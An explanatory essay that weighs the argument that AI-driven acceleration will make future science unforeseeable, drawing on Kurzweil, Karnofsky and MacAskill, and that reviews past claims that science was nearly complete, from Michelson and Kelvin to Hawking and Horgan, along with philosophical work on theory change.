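# Whether accelerating progress will make future science hard to foresee

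## The argument and its premises

Several writers on technology argue that most people expect too little of future science. People assume that progress will continue at its recent pace, which felt modest, and many suspect that scientists have already made the main discoveries. These writers add that if advanced AI produced a century or more of progress in ten years, the result would be as strange to people alive now as the present would be to someone from 1925 or 1825.

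Step by step, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People judge what science will bring by its recent pace, and by a sense that scientists already know the main things.
2. That sense has misled people before.
3. Physical law allows a great deal that nobody has yet found or built.
4. AI could raise the pace of progress tenfold or more.
5. So within about a decade of that rise the world could differ from ours as ours differs from the world of a century or more ago, in ways that present intuition would not supply.

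The *pace of progress* is how much new science and technology appears per calendar year, by some stated measure. The *compression factor* is the number of years the progress would have taken at the earlier pace, divided by the number of calendar years it takes, so a century of progress in a decade is a factor of ten. *Present intuition* is a person's unaided judgement of what the future can plausibly contain, based on the world as it is now.

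Steps 1 and 2 are about the people making the estimate. In 1894, shortly before relativity and quantum theory, the physicist Albert Michelson famously voiced the *near-completeness belief*, the sense that only detail remains. But a low estimate reached by a bad method can still be right, so these two steps give no reason to expect much further progress. The positive case rests on steps 3 and 4. Step 3 concerns *technological headroom*, the gap between what people have built and what known physical law allows. If there were little headroom, faster research would only reach the limit sooner. Step 4 gives no date, so someone who thinks the necessary AI is fifty years off can accept the whole argument. Step 5 depends on an unlisted premise, that the world adopts new inventions nearly as fast as researchers produce them.

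### Large and unforeseeable

Step 5 contains two conclusions, that the change will be large and that nobody can foresee its content. Either can be true without the other, though it is easy to infer one from the other. When a remote village is about to get electricity, most of daily life there will change, but anyone who has spent a week in a nearby town with power can describe how. By contrast, nobody can list the slang that teenagers will coin next year, even though it will change the world very little.

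Unlike the village, the world as a whole has no neighbour to look at, which is a fair reason to suspect that a very large change in science would also be hard to foresee. How hard depends on the *range of foresight*, the number of years of progress over which people's expectations remain useful. Suppose, for illustration, that the range is twenty years. Expectations then remain useful for two decades at the old pace, but for only two years at a compression factor of ten. On this way of counting, acceleration makes surprises come sooner, but it need not make any single discovery more surprising.

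Foresight also comes in degrees. *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007), which discusses the habit of rejecting forecasts because they sound absurd, points out that none of the twentieth century's surprises broke the conservation of energy, a law physicists already had in 1850, though they later had to count mass as a form of energy. Someone in 1850 could have ruled out some futures for good without having any idea what the real one would look like.

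### Some basic distinctions

Science means finding out how the world works, and technology means building things that do a job. The chemists in Berlin who split the uranium nucleus in 1938 were doing science. The reactors and bombs built a few years later were technology.

Invention differs from adoption in a similar way. An invention exists once somebody has made it work, while adoption is its spread into ordinary use, and most of what people notice as change is adoption. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil recalled in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s without the general public noticing. A decade later it again quadrupled in two years, from 20 million to 80 million nodes, and the effect was conspicuous.

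Growth is linear when a quantity gains the same amount each year and exponential when it gains the same percentage. If two economies start at 100, and one gains 2 units a year while the other gains 2 percent, they stand at 110 and 110.4 after five years, a difference nobody living in them could notice. After 35 years they stand at 170 and 200, and after 350 years at 800 and about 102,000.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a definition of the AI in step 4 that many later writers use. His *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* calls it PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", and defines it as a system, or a collection of systems, that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. This is narrower than a machine that can do anything a person can. Karnofsky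 pictured some systems writing papers or designing manufacturing processes, others checking that work, and "manager" systems assigning the tasks.

The argument depends heavily on whether AI does all of the research. If AI did nine tenths of every project instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, projects would finish ten times faster, and improving the AI's share of the work could not speed them up further.

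The philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use a looser measure in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They count the research effort of AI systems as the number of remote human researchers it would take to make the same contribution. Remote researchers can read, calculate, design and advise, but they cannot operate lab equipment such as a centrifuge.

### Who has made the argument

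Kurzweil traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke in the 1950s of technology approaching "some essential singularity", and to I. J. Good, who in the 1960s described machines designing better machines. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularized the word "singularity" with a novel in 1986 and a paper in 1993.

Kurzweil's own contribution was to diagnose step 1, which he named the "intuitive linear view". He argued that people adapt to whatever pace they live with and then assume that future decades will bring change at that same pace. The mistake is natural because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. If the pace doubles every ten years, as Kurzweil held in 2001, it rises by only about 7 percent a year.

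Kurzweil illustrated the argument with a story about a panel where a Nobel laureate said that nobody would see self-replicating nanomachines for a hundred years. Kurzweil replied that a hundred years was a reasonable estimate at the current pace of progress, but that the pace was doubling every decade, so it would take 25 calendar years. His figure can be reconstructed as ten years at twice the present pace, ten at four times and five at eight times (20 + 40 + 40 = 100). This count applies the pace reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the pace rises smoothly instead, the century of progress takes about 30 years. Continuing the first count to 2100 gives Kurzweil's best-known number, about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century.

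By 2007 so many versions were in circulation that Yudkowsky, on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, set about sorting them. He found three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder one:

| School | Core claim | Bold claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions with fair precision |
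| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds cleverer than ours will make a future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about that future |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Cleverer minds can design still cleverer minds | The process runs away at the speed of electronics until it meets physical limits |

Yudkowsky noted that the core claims support one another, while the bold ones tend to conflict. For example, a person cannot give dates for the inventions of 2099 and also hold that nothing about the period can be foreseen. He illustrated the event horizon with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played as well as it does. That is true, but a spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still expect it to win.

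Kurzweil thinks partial foresight is possible. When he finished his first book, in the 1980s, he found it difficult to see past the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. By 2001 he had decided that humans can think abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about what comes afterwards.

Karnofsky took up the argument in the "most important century" blog post series (2021), whose thesis is that AI could bring explosive scientific advancement and, sooner than most people imagine, a "deeply unfamiliar future". *This Can't Go On* describes a "Business As Usual" frame of mind, in which the world economy grows by a few percent a year and always has, and 2019 is much like 2018 and hugely but not crazily different from 1980. This account of the ordinary outlook differs from Kurzweil's because people who think this way already extrapolate exponentially, since growth of a few percent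 a year is exponential. They miss that the percentage itself can change, and that it has risen a great deal over the past several thousand years.

Karnofsky also argued that the present rate of growth cannot last. At 2 percent a year the economy doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size, more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth must therefore eventually stagnate, explode or collapse. This arithmetic gives no reason to expect explosion rather than stagnation or collapse, and it allows for dozens of uneventful centuries first. Karnofsky's case for explosion relies on a feedback loop in which ideas lead to more and better AI researchers, who have more ideas. His evidence that science has sped up is weaker than his evidence on the economy. Isaac Asimov's chronology of discovery starts in 4 million BC, and 553 of its 654 pages cover the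 years after 1500, but Karnofsky concedes that such books may be biased towards the recent past. In his roadmap to the series, he put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring a qualitatively different future, at more than 10 percent by 2036 and about 50 percent by 2060.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the most exact version of the argument. They retell the years from 1925 to 2025 as if everything in them had happened in one decade, and they use a model of research effort to argue that AI will more likely than not produce a century's worth of progress in a decade, unless people agree to slow down. They urge people to prepare now for drone swarms, factories that assemble products atom by atom, and armies loyal to a single ruler. This advice assumes that some developments can be foreseen, but they also allow for technologies that nobody has yet concretely anticipated.

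The argument doesn't require believing that the change is close. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* is a blog essay by a writer who usually argues that people overestimate AI's near-term effects. It dismisses forecasts of massive change within a few years but makes a strong case for an "Unrecognizable Age" within fifty years.

### Who doubts it

Some doubters think that discovery is slowing down. They believe the recent pace felt modest because it was modest, so the people in step 1 are reading the evidence correctly. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. They write that in virtually every field studied, keeping up the same rate of progress takes more and more research effort. Ten times the pace would then take far more than ten times the effort. The objection is most serious for Kurzweil, because under his law technology accelerates of its own accord. It is less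 serious for Karnofsky, who thinks a scarcity of minds holds innovation back and expects AI to end that scarcity.

Others accept that AI may do the thinking but doubt that thinking determines how fast science advances. Drug trials take years no matter how clever the chemist is, and regulators and politicians move at their own speed. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* accepts all this as true "for a while" but responds with a scenario in which somebody lands ten thousand robots on the asteroid Ceres in 2055. No permits are needed there, and the robots double their number every year. The scenario does show that permits and politics are not laws of nature, but it assumes robots that can already build an industrial base without help, which is a large part of what these doubters dispute.

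The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* questions whether a frontier economy can grow much faster than about 3 percent a year, partly because the world lacks enough of the kinds of resources it uses now to produce thirty times today's output. The paper nonetheless predicts faster science and a radically different future. A person can therefore reject explosive economic growth and still accept step 5, if "progress" means something other than GDP.

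Other critics point to earlier forecasts, usually Kurzweil's. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) sceptically recounts his predictions that AI will be able to do everything any human being can by 2029 and that merging with machines will increase human intelligence a billionfold by 2045. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* accuses him of choosing examples that fit his law and leaving out the many technologies that broke it. One reader objected that this common complaint is not much use without specific cases.

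In his exchange with the Nobel laureate, Kurzweil expected self-replicating nanomachines within 25 years of 2001. It is now 2026, and they have not come. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse still listed such machines among the things that a burst of AI research might make possible. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 has held up much better, and three years before its date it no longer looks eccentric. The missed forecast is good evidence against using a smooth curve to date a particular invention, but weaker evidence about the total amount of progress, since a forecaster can be wrong about which inventions arrive and right about how many.

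## Earlier beliefs that science was nearly complete

Step 2 of the argument is that people have wrongly believed before that science was nearly complete. Nearly everyone who defends this step tells the story of physicists in the 1890s who thought their subject was almost finished, just before relativity and quantum theory. Part of that story is well documented, but some of its best-known quotations were invented.

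### Michelson and Jolly

The American physicist Albert Michelson had measured the speed of light more precisely than anyone before him. His July 1894 address at the University of Chicago, *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, began with a warning that it is never safe to say physics has no more marvels in store. He then said that physicists had probably established most of the "grand underlying principles", and that further advances would come chiefly from applying them rigorously. He also cited an unnamed eminent physicist as saying that the future truths of physics would lie in the sixth decimal place.

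Nine years after his Chicago address, Michelson made the claim more bluntly in his book *Light Waves and Their Uses* (1903). He wrote that the more important laws and facts of physics "have all been discovered", and that new discoveries were exceedingly unlikely ever to supplant them. In those nine years, Wilhelm Röntgen had discovered X-rays, Henri Becquerel radioactivity and J. J. Thomson the electron.

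In both texts Michelson was arguing for better instruments. The French physicist Gilles Montambaux (2026), in *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud*, points out that the Chicago speech marked the opening of a new laboratory, and that people who quote Michelson usually leave out what he said about measurement leading to discoveries. Michelson's book gave examples of such discoveries. Astronomers had found Neptune from small irregularities in the motion of Uranus, and Lord Rayleigh had found a new element in the air from a small anomaly in the weight of nitrogen. The element was argon, which Rayleigh and William Ramsay announced about six weeks after the Chicago speech.

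Michelson's advice to look for discoveries in the sixth decimal place proved fairly good. In 1900 experimenters in Berlin made unusually precise measurements of the radiation from hot bodies, and at low frequencies the results departed from the accepted formula. In October Max Planck found a formula that fitted them. By December he could derive it, but only by assuming that matter and radiation exchange energy in packets. Michelson had expected such measurements to reveal new laws without overturning the old ones. He was wrong about that, although the old laws survive as excellent approximations.

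The other good source is a 1924 lecture in which Planck recalled a conversation from some fifty years earlier, when he asked his teacher in Munich, Philipp von Jolly, about the prospects for physics. Jolly described a nearly mature science that would soon take its final form. He said there might still be a speck or a bubble to examine in some corner, but theoretical physics was approaching the completeness that geometry had possessed for centuries. The comparison with geometry was a poor one, because Bernhard Riemann had already described the curved spaces that Einstein would use for general relativity. Later writers often shorten Jolly's answer to a warning that there was nothing left to discover. Planck's version is milder, but he was relying on an old memory, and his own work had since done a great deal to prove Jolly wrong.

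### Kelvin's clouds and the patent office

Many books credit the British physicist Lord Kelvin with saying in 1900 that there was nothing new to discover in physics and that only more precise measurement remained. Oliver Passon reports in *Kelvin's clouds* (2021) that the statement doesn't appear in Kelvin's lecture of that year or in any of his other writings.

In the lecture, Kelvin described two "clouds" over the theory of heat and light. The first was how the Earth could move through the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled, when experiments showed no sign of the motion. Kelvin considered this cloud still "very dense". The second was the equipartition theorem, according to which heat energy spreads evenly over all the ways a molecule can hold it. A molecule of two atoms can hold energy in three ways by travelling, two by rotating and two by vibrating. Each should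 add R/2 to the heat needed to warm a mole of the gas by one degree, where R is the gas constant, so the theory gives 7R/2, but experiments gave about 5R/2. Kelvin spent 45 paragraphs on the theorem. His assistant shuffled numbered cards to simulate thousands of random molecular collisions, and Kelvin concluded that physicists should perhaps give the theorem up.

Special relativity removed the ether problem in 1905, and in 1907 Einstein explained the missing R. Vibrations take up energy only in packets, and at ordinary temperatures a typical collision carries too little energy to supply one. So Kelvin, at 75, had picked out two of the problems that mattered most. Passon checked thirteen retellings in textbooks and popular books and found a mistake in every one. Twelve replaced equipartition with the radiation of hot bodies, which Kelvin had not mentioned. Passon thinks the retellings go wrong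 because a complacent Kelvin makes the revolution that followed look more dramatic.

A similar story claims that a nineteenth-century head of the US Patent Office resigned because there was nothing left to invent. The science journalist John Horgan writes in *Why I Think Science Is Ending*, an essay for Edge, that no American patent official ever did this. The story may have grown out of the office's report for 1843, in which the commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, marvelled at how much people were inventing. He wrote that the yearly advance of invention strained belief and seemed to foretell a time when improvement must end.

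### How common the belief was

Some people did hold this belief. In 1871, James Clerk Maxwell complained of an opinion that physicists would soon have nothing to do but refine the known constants. He rejected it because careful measurement of familiar quantities had repeatedly opened new fields. Montambaux wonders whether Maxwell was the eminent physicist Michelson cited in his Chicago address. If so, Michelson was citing someone who had raised the idea in order to reject it.

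Robert Millikan, who later measured the charge of the electron, recalled sharing a flat in New York in 1894 with a medical student and three social science students, who teased him continually for sticking to a "dead subject" like physics. The physicist Steven Weinberg, who retold the story, judged that complacency was widespread in the late nineteenth century but not universal. The historian Lawrence Badash similarly concluded in *The Completeness of Nineteenth-Century Science* (1972) that the belief that science was nearly complete was real but mild, and never dominated the profession.

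The historian Lorraine Daston's *When Science Went Modern* (2016) describes a different mood. From the middle of the nineteenth century, scientists noticed with dismay that nobody read their papers after ten years or so, and that textbooks needed rewriting several times in a generation. By the 1890s new results were arriving so fast that many felt overwhelmed. The physicist Ernst Mach said that one gradually gets used to science being unfinished and changeable. Henri Poincaré wanted more precise tests of whether Newton's law of gravity could explain everything astronomers saw, and expected the next generation to laugh at his own.

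Daston's clearest case of complacency dates from 1831, when the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that the physical sciences were "continually growing, but never changing". Mill expected many discoveries but thought that none would disturb the foundations. A person can believe that and still feel overwhelmed by new results, which is one way to reconcile Daston's harried scientists with Weinberg's complacent ones. Planck described something similar at a conference in Brussels in 1911. He said the principles of mechanics had worked so well that they had seemed likely to extend to atoms without essential change, but that this hope had proved illusory.

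Gooday and Mitchell, who quote Planck's speech in *Rethinking 'Classical Physics'* (2013), doubt that there was ever a single "classical physics" that anyone could have thought complete. They argue that twentieth-century theorists invented its unity in retrospect to make their own work stand out. In 1900 physicists were still arguing about equipartition, and many considered the ether irrelevant to their laboratory work.

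So step 2 holds in a modest form. Michelson and Jolly were able physicists who wrongly believed that the foundations of physics were nearly complete. But Michelson was speaking at a ceremony and Jolly was advising a student, and the profession never examined and endorsed their claim. Their mistake is therefore weak evidence about how reliable a considered expert judgement of completeness would be.

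### Stent and Hawking

Biologists have held the belief too. In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent argued, according to Kirkus Reviews, that progress was about to end because success had been coming faster and faster. Dickerson, a chemist who reviewed the book at Caltech, outlined Stent's history of genetics, which starts with a "Classic" period when the gene was an abstract idea. In the "Romantic" period, even physicists wondered whether known physics and chemistry could account for the gene. The "Dogmatic" period began with Watson and Crick's double helix in 1953. Stent thought that an academic period of filling in detail had since begun.

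Within eight years biologists had learned to splice DNA from different organisms and to read its sequence quickly. They had also found that the genes of higher organisms are split into separate pieces, which hardly anyone had expected. Yet the basic scheme that Stent's generation worked out still holds: cells copy DNA into RNA and use the RNA to build proteins. Stent badly underestimated how much remained to be found, and Mill's description, growing but never changing, would have been more accurate.

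Stephen Hawking took up Newton's old chair at Cambridge in April 1980 with a lecture called "Is the End in Sight for Theoretical Physics?", reprinted in *Black Holes and Baby Universes, and Other Essays* (1994). He suggested that physicists might have a complete and unified theory by the end of the century, but acknowledged that people had held similar hopes before. At the start of the century, he said, they had hoped to explain everything by the mechanics of continuous matter. In the late 1920s, Max Born told visitors to Göttingen that physics would be over in six months. Paul Dirac had just found the equation for the electron, and physicists expected a similar one for the proton, the only other particle they knew. The discovery of the neutron and the nuclear forces showed that physics was not so nearly complete.

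Hawking had reasons for thinking this time was different. Every step to higher energies had revealed a new layer of structure, from atoms to nuclei to protons and neutrons to quarks. He argued that the series must stop at about 10^28 electronvolts, where space and time should cease to be smooth. He also had a candidate for a complete theory, an extension of general relativity called N = 8 supergravity, which specified all the elementary particles, 163 in total. The list did not match the particles experimenters saw. It had room for the carriers of the strong force but only two of the four carriers in the theory of the weak force, so Hawking had to suppose that many known particles were composites.

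By 1985 most theorists had lost confidence in supergravity and moved on to string theory. In his 1998 White House lecture, *Science in the Next Millennium*, Hawking recalled that in 1980 he had given even odds of finding a final theory within twenty years. He said the theory seemed "about the same distance away" and gave even odds of finding it in another twenty years. That period ended in 2018 without a final theory. If the odds were fair and the two periods independent, there was a one in four chance that both predictions would fail, so the missed dates alone don't show that he judged badly. The stronger evidence against his judgement is that supergravity, his only candidate, lost most theorists' support within five years.

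In 1980, Hawking also mentioned a test of theories that unified every force except gravity, which predicted that protons decay with a lifetime of around 10^31 years. Experimenters have since pushed the lower limit past 10^34 years without a confirmed decay. No one has found supersymmetry, the symmetry behind supergravity, either, though Hawking expected in 1998 that CERN would eventually confirm it. Physics World's *Michio Kaku loses superstring Nobel bet* recounts that twenty physicists bet in 2000 that it would be found within ten years, and lost. When the group settled the bet in 2016, Hawking said that he would have voted "No" (Quanta Magazine, 2016).

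By 2002, Hawking had given up this belief. In *Godel and the End of Physics*, Hawking (2002) doubted that any finite set of principles could describe the universe, by analogy with Kurt Gödel's proof that no finite set of axioms is enough to prove every result in mathematics. He said he was glad of this. The closing remark of his 1980 lecture, that computers might replace theoretical physicists altogether if they kept improving, has aged better than the rest of the lecture.

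### Horgan's forecasts

Horgan's *The End of Science* (1996) presents a more careful version of the belief. It argues that the greatest obstacle to pure science, the attempt to understand the universe and our place in it, is its own past success. In Horgan's view, scientists already have an essentially true map of reality, from quarks to galaxies. He thinks what remains is mostly detail, along with some deep questions that nobody can answer, such as why the big bang happened. Horgan calls work on these unanswerable questions "ironic science", which can be interesting, as literary criticism is, but never converges on the truth.

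Ten years later, in *The Final Frontier*, Horgan compared science to the exploration of the Earth, in which explorers still find the occasional new lemur but will not find dinosaurs in a secluded cavern. He added that if knowledge breeds knowledge but there is only so much to discover, science might move fastest just before it reaches that limit. *Theories of Everything*, a 1990s reply to Hawking, also considers the possibility that science will end after a final burst of effort. If that is right, rapid progress is not evidence that much remains to be discovered.

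Some of Horgan's claims are specific enough to check:

| Claim | Year | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| No more discoveries as deep as evolution or quantum mechanics | 1996 | No agreed counterexample |
| Hopes of practical fusion power are fading | 1997 | No commercial plant, but in 2022 an American laboratory got more energy from fusion than its lasers delivered to the target |
| No Nobel Prize for a unified theory by 2020 | 2002 | Correct |
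| Over 350 trials of gene therapy without one unqualified success | 2006 | Out of date: regulators have approved gene therapies for an inherited blindness (2017) and sickle-cell disease (2023) |
| A cure for cancer is as remote as ever | 2006 | No general cure, but the US death rate, adjusted for age, has fallen by about a third since 1991 |

Horgan's Nobel Prize forecast was a bet with the physicist Michio Kaku, for $1,000 a side. Kaku had noticed that string theory produced a breakthrough every eight to ten years, so he expected two more before 2020. Horgan relied on the Nobel judges' insistence on experimental proof, since probing strings directly would take an accelerator 1,000 light years around. *String Theory Does Not Win a Nobel, and I Win a Bet* includes an objection from the physicist Lee Smolin, who had declined to take the other side partly because he disliked the prize as a measure.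 The objection is fair, because Horgan won on the grounds that nobody could test the theories, and that would also be true if a great discovery were just out of experimental reach.

The claim about deep discoveries is harder to assess. In 1998 astronomers announced that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and in *Was I Wrong about “The End of Science”?* Horgan concedes that this comes closest to refuting him. The historian Alex Wellerstein told him that many physicists would call dark matter and dark energy (the name for whatever drives the acceleration) a massive reorientation, if the explanation turns out to be more than a fudge in the original equations. Wellerstein also thought Horgan's criteria were so subjective that it would be very hard for him to be wrong. In Scientific American's *The Beginning of The Ends of Science*, Horgan replied that critics could refute his specific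 predictions, such as that nobody will ever confirm string theory or fully explain the origin of life. However, predictions that something will never happen can't be proved right, because they have no end date. In *The End of Physics?*, Horgan (2025) "reluctantly" keeps to his prediction, though he now hopes that quantum computers might revive physics.

Horgan's predictions have held up better for pure science than for applied science, where he also thought the limits were coming into sight. His record on applied science matters more for the argument about AI, because new technology can transform daily life without any new law of nature.

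### What past failures can show

The physicist John Platt (1965) made the usual inductive argument in *The Step to Man*: conservative scientists had predicted the end of change at various times, and had always turned out wrong. Horgan calls this kind of reasoning faulty, and he has a point. As long as a field keeps producing major discoveries, every past announcement of their end is wrong, and only the last such announcement can be right. The record would therefore be an unbroken run of failures whether the field had one year left or a thousand. That record is a good reason to discount such announcements, but it doesn't show how long major discoveries will continue.

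The list of cases is also short. Jolly, Michelson and Millikan's flatmates all belong to one episode. Born's remark is another, Stent's book a third, and the enthusiasm for final theories in the 1980s a fourth. The fourth includes a 1981 book by the chemist Peter Atkins, quoted in Scientific American's *The Delusion of Scientific Omniscience*, which suggested that fundamental science might be complete "within a generation". Three of the four episodes concern fundamental physics. Hawking's mistake also differed from Michelson's, because Hawking knew that he lacked the final theory and expected it soon, whereas Michelson thought that physicists already had the important laws. Horgan's belief would make a fifth case, and after thirty years nobody has clearly refuted it.

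People also remember wrong predictions better than right ones. Michelson's remark is famous because later discoveries contradicted it. If a geographer said in 1920 that explorers would find no more continents, nobody quotes it now, because it was true. A fair test of the induction has to include fields that did come close to completion.

The list of stable elements is the clearest example of knowledge that really was complete. In 1913 Henry Moseley showed that an element's X-rays reveal its place in a numbered sequence, so chemists could see which numbers were still missing. They found the last stable element, rhenium, in 1925, so a chemist who said in 1930 that the list was complete would have been right. The map of the world's land is similar. Russian sailors found the last large group of islands, Severnaya Zemlya in the Arctic Ocean, in 1913. Knowledge of the human anatomy visible to the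 naked eye has been nearly complete since the nineteenth century, with occasional surprises. In 2015, for example, researchers described lymphatic vessels in the membranes around the mouse brain, contrary to the textbooks.

In each of these fields people could check for gaps instead of relying on a feeling that little was left. The elements have atomic numbers, the globe has a known area, and an anatomist can dissect the whole body. But even with a complete list, other questions about the same subject can remain open, which is one reason the philosopher Nicholas Rescher distinguishes several kinds of completeness. Geographers, for example, knew the outlines of all the continents decades before most geologists accepted, in the 1960s, that the continents move.

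Fundamental physics has no such list with numbered gaps. The closest equivalent is Hawking's limit of 10^28 electronvolts, the energy at which the layers of structure should stop, but it does not specify how many layers there are. Accelerators in 1980 reached about 10^10 electronvolts, and Hawking admitted that it might seem naive to expect only one or two new layers in the remaining eighteen powers of ten. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN reaches a little over 10^13 electronvolts, which leaves about fifteen powers of ten unexplored.

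## What is settled and what remains possible

Rescher set four conditions for a perfected science. It would have to answer every question that is proper by its own standards, predict everything that is predictable by those standards, enable people to do whatever is physically possible for them, and leave no room for further substantial change.

### Four kinds of completeness

Answering every recognised question in a science is easier than it sounds, because a narrow science has few of them. An ancient swordsmith may have been able to answer every question he knew how to ask about a sword, but he could not have asked whether it contained carbon or conducted electricity, because nobody had those concepts.

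Physicists can predict what fraction of a sample of radium will decay in a year, but not when a particular atom will decay. They don't count this as a gap in their knowledge, because according to quantum mechanics the moment of decay is random. If quantum mechanics is wrong about that, they have overlooked a real gap.

As for control, a perfect technology would only have to do what is possible, so it would not need to include a perpetual-motion machine. But people learn what is possible from science, so they could not tell that their technology was finished until their science was finished too. Until then, something they thought impossible might turn out to be possible. "Splitting the atom," for example, once sounded like a contradiction in terms, because "atom" comes from a Greek word for something that cannot be cut.

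Michelson thought physics had reached its final form. Newton's mechanics stood for about two centuries, and a physicist in 1880 had no good reason to think it would change. Rescher points out that lacking a good reason to expect change is not the same as having a good reason to rule it out.

Rescher concluded that nobody could ever establish that science as a whole was complete in any of these senses, and that seems right. But one part of science can be complete in one sense and incomplete in others. The rules of chess are final and fit on a page, yet players have explored only a tiny fraction of the possible games. Similarly, the laws governing ordinary matter could be final while people's control over matter is still crude. The argument about AI depends mainly on that control being incomplete.

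Rescher also argued that nobody can estimate how much knowledge is still missing. Geologists can estimate how much oil remains undiscovered because they know how big the Earth is and how much of it they have explored. Nobody knows how much there is to know, so nobody can say what share of it people already have. Any estimate would have to rely on the current scientific picture of nature, which may itself be incomplete.

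Nobody knows how much there is to discover, which is a problem both for Horgan, who thinks scientists have already made the main discoveries, and for anyone who says that most of science still lies ahead. Technology is different because a law of physics sometimes limits how well a device can perform, and engineers can calculate how far they are from that limit.

### Whether present theories will last

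In the 1890s, while Michelson was describing the laws of physics as secure, writers in Paris were declaring science bankrupt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* quotes Leo Tolstoy, who wrote in 1893 that later generations would regard some of his century's science much as his contemporaries regarded medieval scholasticism. The physiologist Charles Richet replied by drawing the opposite conclusion from science's past. In 1823 two researchers had been almost certain that nobody would ever isolate the colouring matter of blood, but forty years later chemists had isolated haemoglobin.

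Philosophers now call Tolstoy's argument the *pessimistic induction*, and they usually discuss Larry Laudan's 1981 version. Laudan listed theories that had been successful in their day but relied on things that don't exist, such as phlogiston (a substance that burning objects supposedly gave off), caloric (a fluid that was supposed to be heat) and the ether. He guessed that for every successful past theory whose entities are real, one could find half a dozen whose entities are not. On the usual reading, he inferred that today's successful theories are probably false too. If so, current science may be a poor guide even to what is impossible.

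One weakness of Laudan's evidence is that he chose his examples to make a point. Moti Mizrahi collected 124 theories from various sources and drew 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 72 percent of the 40, had abandoned 15 percent and were debating 12 percent. This sample is probably biased too, because modern sources give more room to theories that are still in use.

Peter Lewis found a more basic flaw. A long list of successful but false theories may show only that true theories used to be rare. Suppose that scientists propose 1,000 theories and only 20 are true. All 20 true theories succeed in experiments, and so do 5 percent of the 980 false ones, which makes 49. Only 29 percent of the 69 successful theories are true. Success is still a good test, because it raises a theory's chance of being true from 2 percent to 29 percent. If scientists later became better at proposing theories,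 so that half were true, about 95 percent of the theories that passed the same test would be true.

Much of a rejected theory also tends to survive. Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects by treating light as a vibration of the ether. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept his equations. Newton's theory of gravity accounts for 531 arcseconds per century of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, and Einstein kept that result and explained the remaining 43. Engineers could still use Newton's laws to design safe bridges after Einstein presented his theory in 1915.

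#### The growth of science

Ludwig Fahrbach (2009), in *How the growth of science ends theory change*, objects that Laudan's examples are too old. The numbers of scientists and journal articles have doubled every 15 to 20 years for about three centuries. If the total amount of scientific work doubles every 20 years, the total 60 years ago was an eighth of what it is now, so seven eighths of all scientific work was done in the last 60 years. In general, with a doubling time of D years, the share done in the last T years is 1 − 2^(−T/D).

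Fahrbach cautiously estimates that at least 80 percent of all scientific work has been done since 1950, and at least 95 percent since 1915. Scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, so those changes happened during the first 5 percent of that work. Since then, he argues, the most successful theories have hardly changed. His examples include evolution, the periodic table and the theory that bacteria or viruses cause infectious diseases.

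He also calculates how often theories would be overturned if the old rate per article still held. Between 1600 and 1915, physicists changed their theory of light at least four times, while scientists in all fields published about 3 million articles. That is more than one change per million articles. Scientists now publish over 6 million articles a year, so at that rate there would be a revolution about every two months, and there clearly isn't.

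Fahrbach's list leaves out fundamental physics, which he says needs separate treatment. This is a large omission, because most of the premature announcements of completeness concerned that field. His measure is also questionable. Florian Müller points out that basic results usually take less work than progress in an advanced science, so a thousand articles today may test a theory less thoroughly than a thousand did in 1800. Charles Peirce similarly observed in the nineteenth century that William Wollaston had made great chemical discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea-tray, and that a thousand well-equipped chemists could no longer match them.

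Brad Wray's more fundamental objection is that, under steady exponential growth, the 60 years before any date contain 87 percent of all work done up to then. A physicist in 1900 could have said correctly that Newton's mechanics had survived nearly all the research ever done, yet Einstein replaced it within fifteen years. So the growth of science cannot by itself show that the present is special.

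In *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, Fahrbach argues that evidence has improved in quality as well as quantity, so that today's best theories are far more successful than the refuted ones ever were. Two examples from Mario Alai's *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science* illustrate the difference. In the 1840s, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams used Newton's theory to predict Neptune's position to within about a degree, which a random guess would achieve about once in 180 tries. The modern quantum theory of light and electrons predicts the strength of the electron's magnetism to about one part in 20 million.

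However, a theory can make precise, correct predictions and still be wrong. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld correctly derived the fine splitting in the spectrum of hydrogen by assuming that electrons circle the nucleus in definite orbits, but physicists gave up those orbits within about ten years. The better defence of current theories is to consider the evidence for each one separately. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, Wray's reasoning would make general relativity as likely to be overturned as the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, which ignores the evidence for general relativity.

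#### Theories nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, proposed a different induction in 2006, based on what he calls the problem of *unconceived alternatives*. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, but they can only eliminate rivals that someone has thought of. In 1850, for example, the known motions of the planets fitted general relativity as well as they fitted Newton's theory, but nobody could compare the two because general relativity didn't exist until 1915. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly missed good alternatives in this way, so today's scientists are probably missing some too.

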